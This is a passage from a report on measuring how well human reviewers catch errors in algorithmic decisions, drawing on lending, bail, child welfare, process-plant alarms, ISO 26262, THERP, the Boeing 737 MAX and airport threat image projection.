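Officer A seems to have information that isn't in the model. Officer C's firms defaulted about as often as the model predicted, whether C had raised or lowered their ratings, so C's overrides made the ratings less accurate. Officer B's firms defaulted less often than the model predicted but more often than B's ratings implied. The bank in the EBA exchange proposed treating a result like B's as a sign that overrides were distorting the estimates, though B's ratings could have been right and the 15 defaults bad luck.

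If the bank looked only at the total, it would see 48 defaults among 1,500 upgraded firms, where the model predicted 60 and the officers 30. It might conclude that all its officers were slightly too generous. The breakdown by officer shows that it should trust A's upgrades and investigate C's.

The bank should also compare these firms with others that the model put in the 4% grade and the officers left there. If a recession doubled everyone's defaults, A would have about 18 defaults and look no better than the model, but the bank could see the recession's effect in the doubled defaults among firms that stayed in the grade.

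Real banks will often have too few overrides for such clear results. An officer who upgrades 50 firms should see two defaults on average if the model is right and one if the officer is right. The chance of no defaults is 13% in the first case and 36% in the second, so one year without defaults is only weak evidence of the officer's judgement. The bank would have to combine several years of data, or group officers who override for similar reasons.

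The bank can't calculate a catch rate from overrides alone, even with a large sample, because they leave out the errors that officers let stand. It can look for those errors among the ratings nobody changed, and Article 174 already requires it to test the model's outputs against outcomes. With records of both overridden and unchanged ratings, it could estimate how much its officers improve the ratings of the firms it lends to.

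### Why the outcomes of refused loans are missing

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which can also bias its analysis of overrides. Suppose a model predicts a 5% default rate for 1,000 applicants, and loan officers downgrade them to a grade with a 12% default rate, which is the group's true average. The bank refuses the 600 weakest, of whom 96 would have defaulted, and lends to the other 400, of whom 24 default. The bank sees a default rate of 6%, close to the model's 5%. The officers' estimate looks far too pessimistic because the bank acted on it by refusing the riskiest applicants.

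The bias can also make officers' decisions look better than they are. If they refuse 100 of the 1,000 firms that a model recommends and 27 of the other 900 default, the bank sees a respectable 3% default rate. Its records would be the same whether the refused firms would have defaulted at 30%, which would make the refusals valuable, or at 3%, in which case the officers turned away 97 good customers without lowering the default rate.

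A bank could find out whether the applicants its officers want to refuse would repay by lending to a random sample of them, but that means making some loans it expects to lose money on. Credit bureau records can show how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans probably had different terms.

A third method compares strict and lenient officers. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications from firms to a strict officer and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict officer approves 800, of which 16 default, and the lenient officer approves 900, of which 27 default. If the lenient officer would approve every firm the strict one would, the extra 100 approvals account for about 11 defaults, so the firms that only the strict officer would refuse default at about 11%. This method still can't estimate the default rate among the 100 firms that both would refuse.

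Bail decisions have the same problem. If a judge releases a defendant against a risk score's advice and the defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but no one can tell when a judge has detained someone who would have come back to court without incident. Judges who want a clean record therefore have a reason to detain too many people.

### Loan officers with the final say

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, where officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back alongside the model, partly because it wanted to reach a broader set of small businesses that are harder to judge from data.

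The model now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned.

On average, the officers increased profit, mainly by changing loan sizes. They added more when their notes contained information the model would struggle to use, such as support from the borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours or around national holidays. They also did worse when they asked for hard data that the AI had already processed, which the researchers treat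 as a sign of distrust in the algorithm.

The differences were modest. The officers' contribution had a standard deviation of about 6% of the money lent. Measures of soft information were associated with gains of about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, measures of personal interest with losses of about 0.6 to 1.0 points, and distrust and fatigue with losses of 0.2 to 1.4 points.

In July 2024 the company began to include the quality of approved loans, such as their default rate, in officers' evaluations. Afterwards soft information helped more and personal interests did less damage, but distrust and fatigue did more damage. Holding people accountable for results, as the EU rule tries to do, may therefore improve their motives without making them more attentive.

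This is good evidence from real loans, but it covers only loans that officers approved, so it misses any borrowers they refused who would have been profitable. The comparison also depends on estimating how borrowers would have behaved with loans of a different size.

In an earlier experiment, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to lenders who sell goods on credit. A randomly chosen half of the lenders received a slider that let them add their own judgement to the score. According to Chen and colleagues, lenders with more discretion saw a greater reduction in credit risk, especially on private clients without social media accounts. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, adds that larger orders followed the lenders' departures from the recommended credit line, so the lenders weren't just refusing more business.

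In another field experiment, Tian Lu of Arizona State University varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of corrections. Evaluators who saw the factors didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, because they could spot cases where its reasons contradicted each other. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, but decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed too often. Lu gave no figures in the interview and didn't explain how the study identified good borrowers among the people refused.

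Evidence from investment advice is also encouraging. In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) found that giving a human banker the final say over AI advice didn't lower the quality of the advice.

However, people do much worse when they replace the algorithm than when they correct it selectively. *Rise of the Machines* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complex ones, where a bank might think a person is most needed.

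*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) casts doubt on selective overrides as well, citing earlier research that found most lender overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already had an advantage. Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict this. A minority of very good overrides could produce a positive average, and the results measure profit, which an officer can raise while treating some groups unfairly.

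### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

In summer 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

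The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and also borrowed money and chose how much to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" kind used the applicant's gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" kind did not use gender or nationality.

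The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

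The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead and were less likely to choose Italians. So the warning didn't stop the AI's bias from affecting the final decisions.

But the professionals often rejected the AI's advice, and they were no better at rejecting it when it was discriminatory. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, yet those with AI earned no more than those without it.

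This was an online task with small payments, and nobody received a real job or bank loan, although *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes it as a field experiment. The professionals also saw only a few facts about each applicant, all of which the generic AI had used. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said that their advantage in real life was judging the particular person, which the experiment did not let them do. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

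The study also shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as an error. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the banking model's measured accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. A reviewer who corrected for the generic model's bias might therefore have predicted repayment less well, and an audit based only on repayments would count some of those corrections as mistakes. A bank that relies on reviewers to prevent discrimination has to measure discrimination separately. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre advises continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

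### Judges who depart from risk scores

In many US courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates.

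Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how good such overrides were in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing judges who received similar cases more or less at random. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. An average over all the judges would hide that minority, which is a good argument for the EU rule's requirement to report results for each person.

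Overrides can also affect groups unequally. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research by Albright on a Kentucky reform that set a default bail decision based on the defendant's risk score. Judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention.

Some of these overrides may reflect a different view of what bail is for. A judge might release a low-earning parent despite a poor score because the family would lose its home if the parent were detained. Even if the score is accurate, that decision could be reasonable and shouldn't be counted as an error. But a different view of bail doesn't explain why judges in Kentucky treated comparable defendants differently by race.

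### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

The best natural experiment on whether reviewers notice a faulty algorithm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused errors in some of the data used to calculate the score, and the staff didn't know.

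In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. The score influenced staff, but they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

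The result is encouraging because nobody staged the errors and the staff were doing their normal jobs. However, the researchers used the corrected score as their standard. The staff's movement towards that score shows that they resisted the fault, but the score could still be wrong about a particular child.

In a later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated. The staff's actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Human discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, so its effect on discrimination has to be measured in each place.

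### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working without AI.

The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as a reviewer does. Combining people with AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This suggests that people who are worse than the AI overall often can't tell which of its outputs to reject.

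The −0.23 doesn't measure how much review changes an AI system's error rate, because in some of the experiments the people were better than the AI, and a combination could do worse than the people but still better than the AI. The experiments also came out between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's much more capable systems.

Later research fits the same pattern fairly well. In recent clinical trials, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The lending experiment Lu describes is an exception, since people improved on an already very accurate algorithm. They did so by making a few well-chosen overrides, and some were helped by seeing the algorithm's reasons.

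### When overrides help

Overrides are most likely to reduce errors when the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks. The officers in Zhejiang talked to the borrower, and the staff in Allegheny County heard the call. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also describes a trial at Georgia State University in which about two thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm didn't have.

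A model can also lack information because the world has changed since its data were collected. *When Models Fail* (2025) finds that default rates on automatically underwritten car loans rose substantially when COVID-19 made the data less reliable. A loan officer who knew that a borrower's restaurant had closed could have corrected a score based on last year's income.

Overrides are more likely to add errors when reviewers reconsider the same facts the model used. They can add discrimination when reviewers rely on their own preferences, as happened with nationality in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

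Reviewers with extra information can still decide badly if they have a reason to misuse it or are too tired to use it well. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a bank that began paying loan officers by volume. The officers made 31% more loans and relied more on hard data, and the default rate rose by 24% even though the loans looked no different on paper. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) found that using soft information led to worse loans at a US credit union when officers were busy, as well as before weekends and around national holidays.

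A bank could test this by requiring officers to record any information behind an override that wasn't in the model's inputs. It could compare the overrides that cite such information with those based only on a different judgment of the same inputs. If overrides of the second kind do no better than the model, the bank could stop allowing them.

### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers override 60 of the 1,000. If 50 of the overrides correct an error and 10 reverse a correct decision, 60 errors remain. If 10 correct an error and 50 reverse a correct decision, 140 errors remain. The override rate is 6% in both cases.

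A low override rate can reflect skill or pressure. Lu's evaluators improved their decisions without disagreeing much more often. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019, and advisers could change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes. Their offices will record few overrides even if the algorithm performs badly.

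High override rates are just as ambiguous. The lenders with a slider used their discretion and reduced their credit risk, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study rejected nearly half of the AI's advice in some comparisons and gained nothing from doing so.

A falling override rate is no easier to interpret, since the developers may have fixed a fault in the model or the officers may have stopped checking.

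## Process plants, cars and airliners: human response given a number

Engineers in some older industries write down how often they expect a person to respond correctly, and accept a less reliable machine on that basis. AI regulators have mostly avoided making the credit explicit in this way. The number engineers use is often assumed rather than measured.

### The operator and the alarm

Companies that handle dangerous chemicals often use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to decide how many safeguards a process needs. The analyst estimates how often something could start an accident, then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. A safeguard that fails one time in ten has a risk reduction factor of 10.

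Take a petrol tank whose filling control fails once every ten years. A high-level alarm tells an operator to close a valve, and if the operator doesn't, an automatic shut-off should stop the flow. If the operator fails one time in ten and the shut-off one time in a hundred, the tank overflows this often:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

With the operator, there is one overflow every 10,000 years, compared with one every 1,000 years without. If the company's limit is one every 10,000 years, crediting the operator means it doesn't have to make the shut-off ten times more reliable.

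Official guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, gives 0.1 as the typical assumption for the probability that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to respond correctly. A company may be able to claim a probability as low as 0.01, but only if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also treats a risk reduction factor of 10 as a legal and engineering threshold. If a company claims more than that for an alarm and its operator, HSE treats the two together as a safety instrumented system, the category that covers automatic shutdowns.

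HSE passes on industry guidance about what a safety alarm needs:

- The alarm is independent of the process control system.
- The operator has a written procedure that is simple, obvious and always the same, and has trained in it.
- The alarm stands out from others, has the highest priority and stays on view while it is active.
- The company states the workload and performance it claims for the operator, and verifies them.

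The last condition goes beyond what FDA or the EU AI Act asks of companies that rely on a reviewer.

The operator also needs enough time. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a failure probability of 0.1 is justified, based partly on how long the operator needs to decide and act. Suppose a tank overflows ten minutes after the alarm, and the operator needs one minute to notice, three to decide and eight to reach the valve. The response takes twelve minutes, so the company should claim no risk reduction for it, however skilled the operator is.

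The alarm's independence from the filling control matters just as much. If they share a level gauge and the gauge sticks, the control fails and the alarm doesn't sound. The operator then can't help, and the overflow frequency for that fault is ten times the calculated value. If the alarm has a separate gauge that fails 5% of the time, and the operator misses 10% of the alarms that sound, the layer fails 14.5% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1). It therefore reduces risk by a factor of about 6.9, not 10.

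Practitioners disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to the operator. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some give no credit and others claim a factor of more than 10. Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, points out that the international standard for these systems mentions human factors but gives little or no help with including them in LOPA. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, notes that most tasks in a chemical plant are fairly simple, but that an operator responding to an alarm almost always has other tasks under way.

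King (2015) warns in *LOPA* that the method's simplicity can create a false sense of security. If the operator at the petrol tank fails half the time, overflows will be five times as frequent as the company calculated. They will still happen only once in 2,000 years on average, so the company is unlikely to discover its mistake from an overflow.

### Drivers who can avoid harm

Carmakers give drivers a similar credit under ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the international standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. Under Part 3, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often drivers are in situations where it matters, and whether people could avoid the harm, which is called controllability. The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D having the most demanding requirements for design and testing.

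The table shows the levels for a hazard that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

| Controllability class | Drivers or other road users able to avoid harm | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | More than 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

Distractions such as a sudden jump in radio volume fall into a further class, C0, and need no safety level. ISO gives loss of engine power in a fast bend as an example of C2, because most drivers can still hold their path. Brake failure is an example of C3.

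To support a C2 rating, a carmaker can introduce the fault in a test with 20 drivers. If all 20 cope, the same calculation as for FDA's tests with 15 users gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

As many as 14% of drivers might fail, though C2 allows no more than 10%. ISO acknowledges that the test proves only 85% controllability, but accepts it as adequate evidence for C2.

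The test is more defensible than it seems, because a carmaker with a borderline design will usually fail it. If exactly 90% of drivers could control the fault, all 20 would succeed only about 12% of the time. But it is still odd that the standard accepts evidence that falls short of its own threshold.

For C1, the class that gives the largest credit for a driver's response, the evidence can be weaker still, because it need not include a test of drivers. Weitzel (2013), in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*, calculates that proving 99% controllability would require testing 299 drivers without a failure. ISO says such a test may not be feasible and lets engineers rely on expert judgement instead.

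ISO does add some protection. Engineers in reasonable doubt about a rating must choose the more cautious one. They must also record which driver actions they relied on to reduce risk, specify the controls drivers will have, and validate their assumptions on the finished system. An investigator can later find out exactly what a carmaker expected of the driver, which is rarely possible for a doctor using exempt decision-support software.

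The assumed driver is not tired, has a licence and obeys the law. This assumption becomes a problem when a car steers itself most of the time and the driver's attention wanders. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined this problem in a study of automatic lane centring. It identified five hazards, such as the system switching off without warning, and rated each at several levels of automation.

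The analysts rated five hazards for cars that steer and control their speed but need the driver to keep watching. Four needed level B if the design ensured that the driver stayed engaged, and level D if it didn't. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, needed level D in both cases.

The analysts had good reason to doubt that drivers would keep watching, since people had reportedly misused such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. One study suggested that an inattentive driver could begin steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, but others found that the driver's attention took around 10 seconds to return to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds. The analysts gave the driver credit for watching only if the design kept the driver engaged, whereas a regulator who credits human review usually assumes that the reviewer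 is paying attention.

A car without a driver has no human response to credit. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the car's backup system instead, by how reliably it can bring the car to a safe state in time. The rating the designers claimed would be compared with the one the test evidence supports in each set of driving conditions. If the evidence fell one class short, the company would have to qualify its claim, test more or restrict where the car drives. Three of the six researchers work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the proposal is not part of the standard. But the same comparison would suit human review. For example, a hospital could claim that its night-shift radiologists catch a certain share of AI errors, test that claim, and stop relying on them for the kinds of error they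 miss.

### Two checkers who make the same mistakes

One person's mistake can make the next person's more likely. LOPA mostly assumes this doesn't happen, but nuclear engineers have a formula for it. Their field, human reliability analysis, estimates how often people fail at particular tasks and how those failures combine. A 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann introduced a widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

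Suppose two people check the same work and each, working alone, misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. But the second checker may trust the first, read the same misleading document or find the same cases hard. THERP therefore has five levels of dependence, and the analyst chooses one based on how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in place and time.

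Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five levels fit one formula. If k is the second person's failure rate when working independently and a is the degree of dependence, then once the first person has failed:

chance that the second person also fails = a + (1 − a)k

For two checkers who each miss 10%, the formula gives these results.

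| Dependence | a | Second checker misses, of the errors the first missed | Errors that get past both | Risk reduction factor of the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 10 |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 6.9 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 1 |

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their dependence is high, the second misses (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55% of the errors that the first missed. This means 5.5% of errors get past both, while an organisation that assumed independence would expect 1%. The same problem affects the EU's requirement for two people to verify a biometric match.

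The formula is useful, but its values for *a* are guesses. Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when better data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a*, the dependence between two actions, from the mistakes of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, it ranged from about 20% to 100%, always above THERP's "moderate" level. Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions used different parts of the control display. But each estimate relied on only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in just one or two of them. A pair that never failed together would have scored zero, and the eight examples included no such pair. The results are also weak evidence about reviewers, because the actions were successive steps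 in one procedure rather than one person checking another.

The formula can still help interpret the experiments with clinicians. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians working alone got 29% of questions wrong, but when the AI was wrong, 66% of their final answers were wrong too. Those figures give a ≈ 0.52, almost exactly THERP's value for high dependence, though a match this close is partly a coincidence.

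### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a design can depend on an assumed human response. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, Boeing added a system called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. MCAS could lower the nose by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a false reading could make it push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

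Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct this. They would pull back on the control column, use the switches on it to return the stabiliser to its proper position and, if the problem continued, follow a memorised procedure for cutting off the electric motor. By this reasoning, pilots didn't need to know that MCAS existed, because the symptoms would resemble a fault they had already trained for.

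In 2020, an investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that federal guidance also assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. It found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic.

FAA guidance sets the acceptable frequency of a failure according to its consequences. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. No single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it expected pilots to deal with it. Indonesia's accident investigators later concluded that wrong assumptions about the crew's response had helped make reliance on one sensor seem acceptable.

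Nobody assigned the pilots a risk reduction factor, but reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major allows it to occur 10,000 times as often. If a fault happens once every 100,000 hours and pilots fail to control it one time in a hundred, it will cause a crash once every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. A LOPA analyst would need special justification to claim even a 99% success rate for the pilots.

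### What the crews faced, and what changed

Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap* reports that all 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

In both cases, the false sensor reading activated MCAS, made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. The crews had to work out which of these warnings mattered while MCAS was pushing the nose down. When pilots corrected the stabiliser with their switches, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again.

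The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault, switched off the electric motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand. Pilots had to respond correctly within a short time, and Boeing had assumed in its analysis that they would.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both foreign investigations, published its findings in September 2019. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the announcement that the pilots had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading that would cause it, so its test pilots didn't face the other warnings that reading would also set off. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's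 conclusion that the combination of alerts "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the correct procedure.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) made seven recommendations to FAA. They asked it to:

- make Boeing reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking into account every alert the crew might see at the same time
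- require the same of other airliners, and tell foreign regulators about the problem
- develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, with help from human factors experts, and then write them into its rules and guidance
- develop standards for cockpit tools that help pilots identify the underlying fault, and then require such tools.

FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020. The safety issues listed in FAA's review of the aircraft include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, the extent of its control over the stabiliser, and the crew's recognition and response. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column. Boeing and FAA also changed the procedures and training, but most of the improvement came from making the design less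 dependent on pilots responding quickly.

Congress went further in December 2020, requiring FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess the safety of significant design changes. In December 2022, it also required a better system for measuring the wing's angle to the air and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. FAA has told airlines to expect instructions for fitting this equipment once it approves the 737-10, the longest version of the MAX. PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops* reports that FAA also plans to evaluate the changes for the other MAX models.

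The FAA revised its main rule on the safety of airliner systems in August 2024, chiefly to address equipment faults that can stay hidden until something else fails. Progress on testing human response seems slower. GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes and identified pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among the main topics. In December 2024 it released a method for predicting crew errors, which is listed on the page of its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*.

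GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* finds that industry guidance still lacks detailed criteria for choosing test pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft. An experienced test pilot may recognise an unusual fault that would confuse an ordinary crew at the end of a long shift. AI companies have the same problem when they test human review with a few enthusiastic experts.

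### Reviewing an AI judgement is not like answering an alarm

The plant operator's factor of 10 should not be applied to someone who reviews AI decisions, because the operator hears an alarm when something is wrong. When an AI system recommends the wrong drug or rejects a good job applicant, the output usually looks much like a correct one, so the reviewer has to notice the error before responding to it.

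If a reviewer corrects 90% of the errors they notice but notices only half, the catch rate is 45%. The risk reduction factor is then at most 1.8, even though the reviewer responds to the errors they notice as reliably as HSE's typical operator. The reviewer is more like the inattentive driver in NHTSA's study than like that operator, because both the reviewer and the driver are watching a system that usually works. Alarms don't always solve the problem. The MAX crews had several and still had to work out what they meant.

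The correct response is also harder to define in advance. An operator can follow a procedure to close a particular valve whenever a particular alarm sounds, but a loan officer who suspects a mistake has to work out the right answer and may replace one bad decision with another.

A LOPA calculation usually also leaves out wrong overrides. Shutting down a healthy plant costs the company money but is normally safe, whereas a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis can hurt the patient.

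Giving the reviewer an alarm is one way to make the comparison fairer. Suppose an AI system makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a separate program flags 70% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer sees 825 flags, 350 of which mark real errors. If they correct 90% of the flagged errors and 20% of the unflagged ones, they remove 345 errors. If they also spoil 10% of the flagged correct outputs and leave the unflagged ones unchanged, they add about 48. The total falls from 500 to about 203, a factor of about 2.5. But if the flagging program shares the AI system's training data and blind spots, it will miss the errors that matter most, like an alarm wired to the same stuck gauge.

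An organisation can use its reviewers' normal work to measure what share of AI errors they catch, rather than rely on a rate from another industry, because a reviewer may see hundreds of AI outputs in a week. Plant operators' failure rate is harder to measure this way because a safety alarm may sound less than once a year.

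## Airport screening and planted errors: measuring the catch rate in live work

Airports routinely measure how often screeners catch planted threats during normal work. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Screeners are searching bags rather than checking an AI system's output, so the airports' results don't transfer directly to AI review, but the method could.

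### How threat image projection works

A screener logs in to the X-ray machine with a personal ID and examines bags as usual. Occasionally, the software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software displays a message that the weapon was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener clears the bag, the software displays a message that the screener missed a fictional weapon. The software records each result, and the screener's hit rate is the share of fictional weapons detected.

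With threat image projection (TIP), airports usually add fake threats to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. TIP also gives screeners practice, because real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise work for years without seeing one.

Some systems show a pre-recorded image of a complete bag instead of adding a weapon to the image of a real one. They can also show pre-recorded bags without a threat, which lets the airport measure false alarms, the screener's equivalent of wrong overrides.

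### What the rules require

The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). In the version that Britain had kept in its own law as of August 2023, they include these requirements:

- The system gives the screener no sign that a fictional image is coming.
- It stores each screener's responses for at least 12 months.
- The national authority regularly checks that the images are realistic, relevant and up to date.
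- Someone evaluates each screener's performance every six months, tells the screener the result and uses it to plan training.

Airports can also use TIP for screeners' regular training, instead of at least six hours of classroom or computer-based training every six months. The image library must then cover at least 1,500 different threat articles in 6,000 images. The UK government publishes a list of approved libraries, *Threat image projection library software* (2016), which it updated in June 2025.

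The regulation's section on TIP sets no minimum hit rate, but many airports apply one. Screeners who fall below it must retrain and pass an image test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). In the United States, a low monthly score also leads to remedial training.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changed the EU's certification rules for X-ray screeners on 1 January 2026. New screeners must now pass a practical test, a standardised image test, and either a theory test or a panel interview. Any institute that certifies them for a national authority must be independent of the companies that employ them. Renewing a certificate used to require an evaluation of the screener's performance on the job, but national authorities can now accept a practical test instead. The regulation left the six-monthly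 evaluations in place.

### What the detection data show

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 fictional images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The average hit rate started below 90% and rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, but they may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year.

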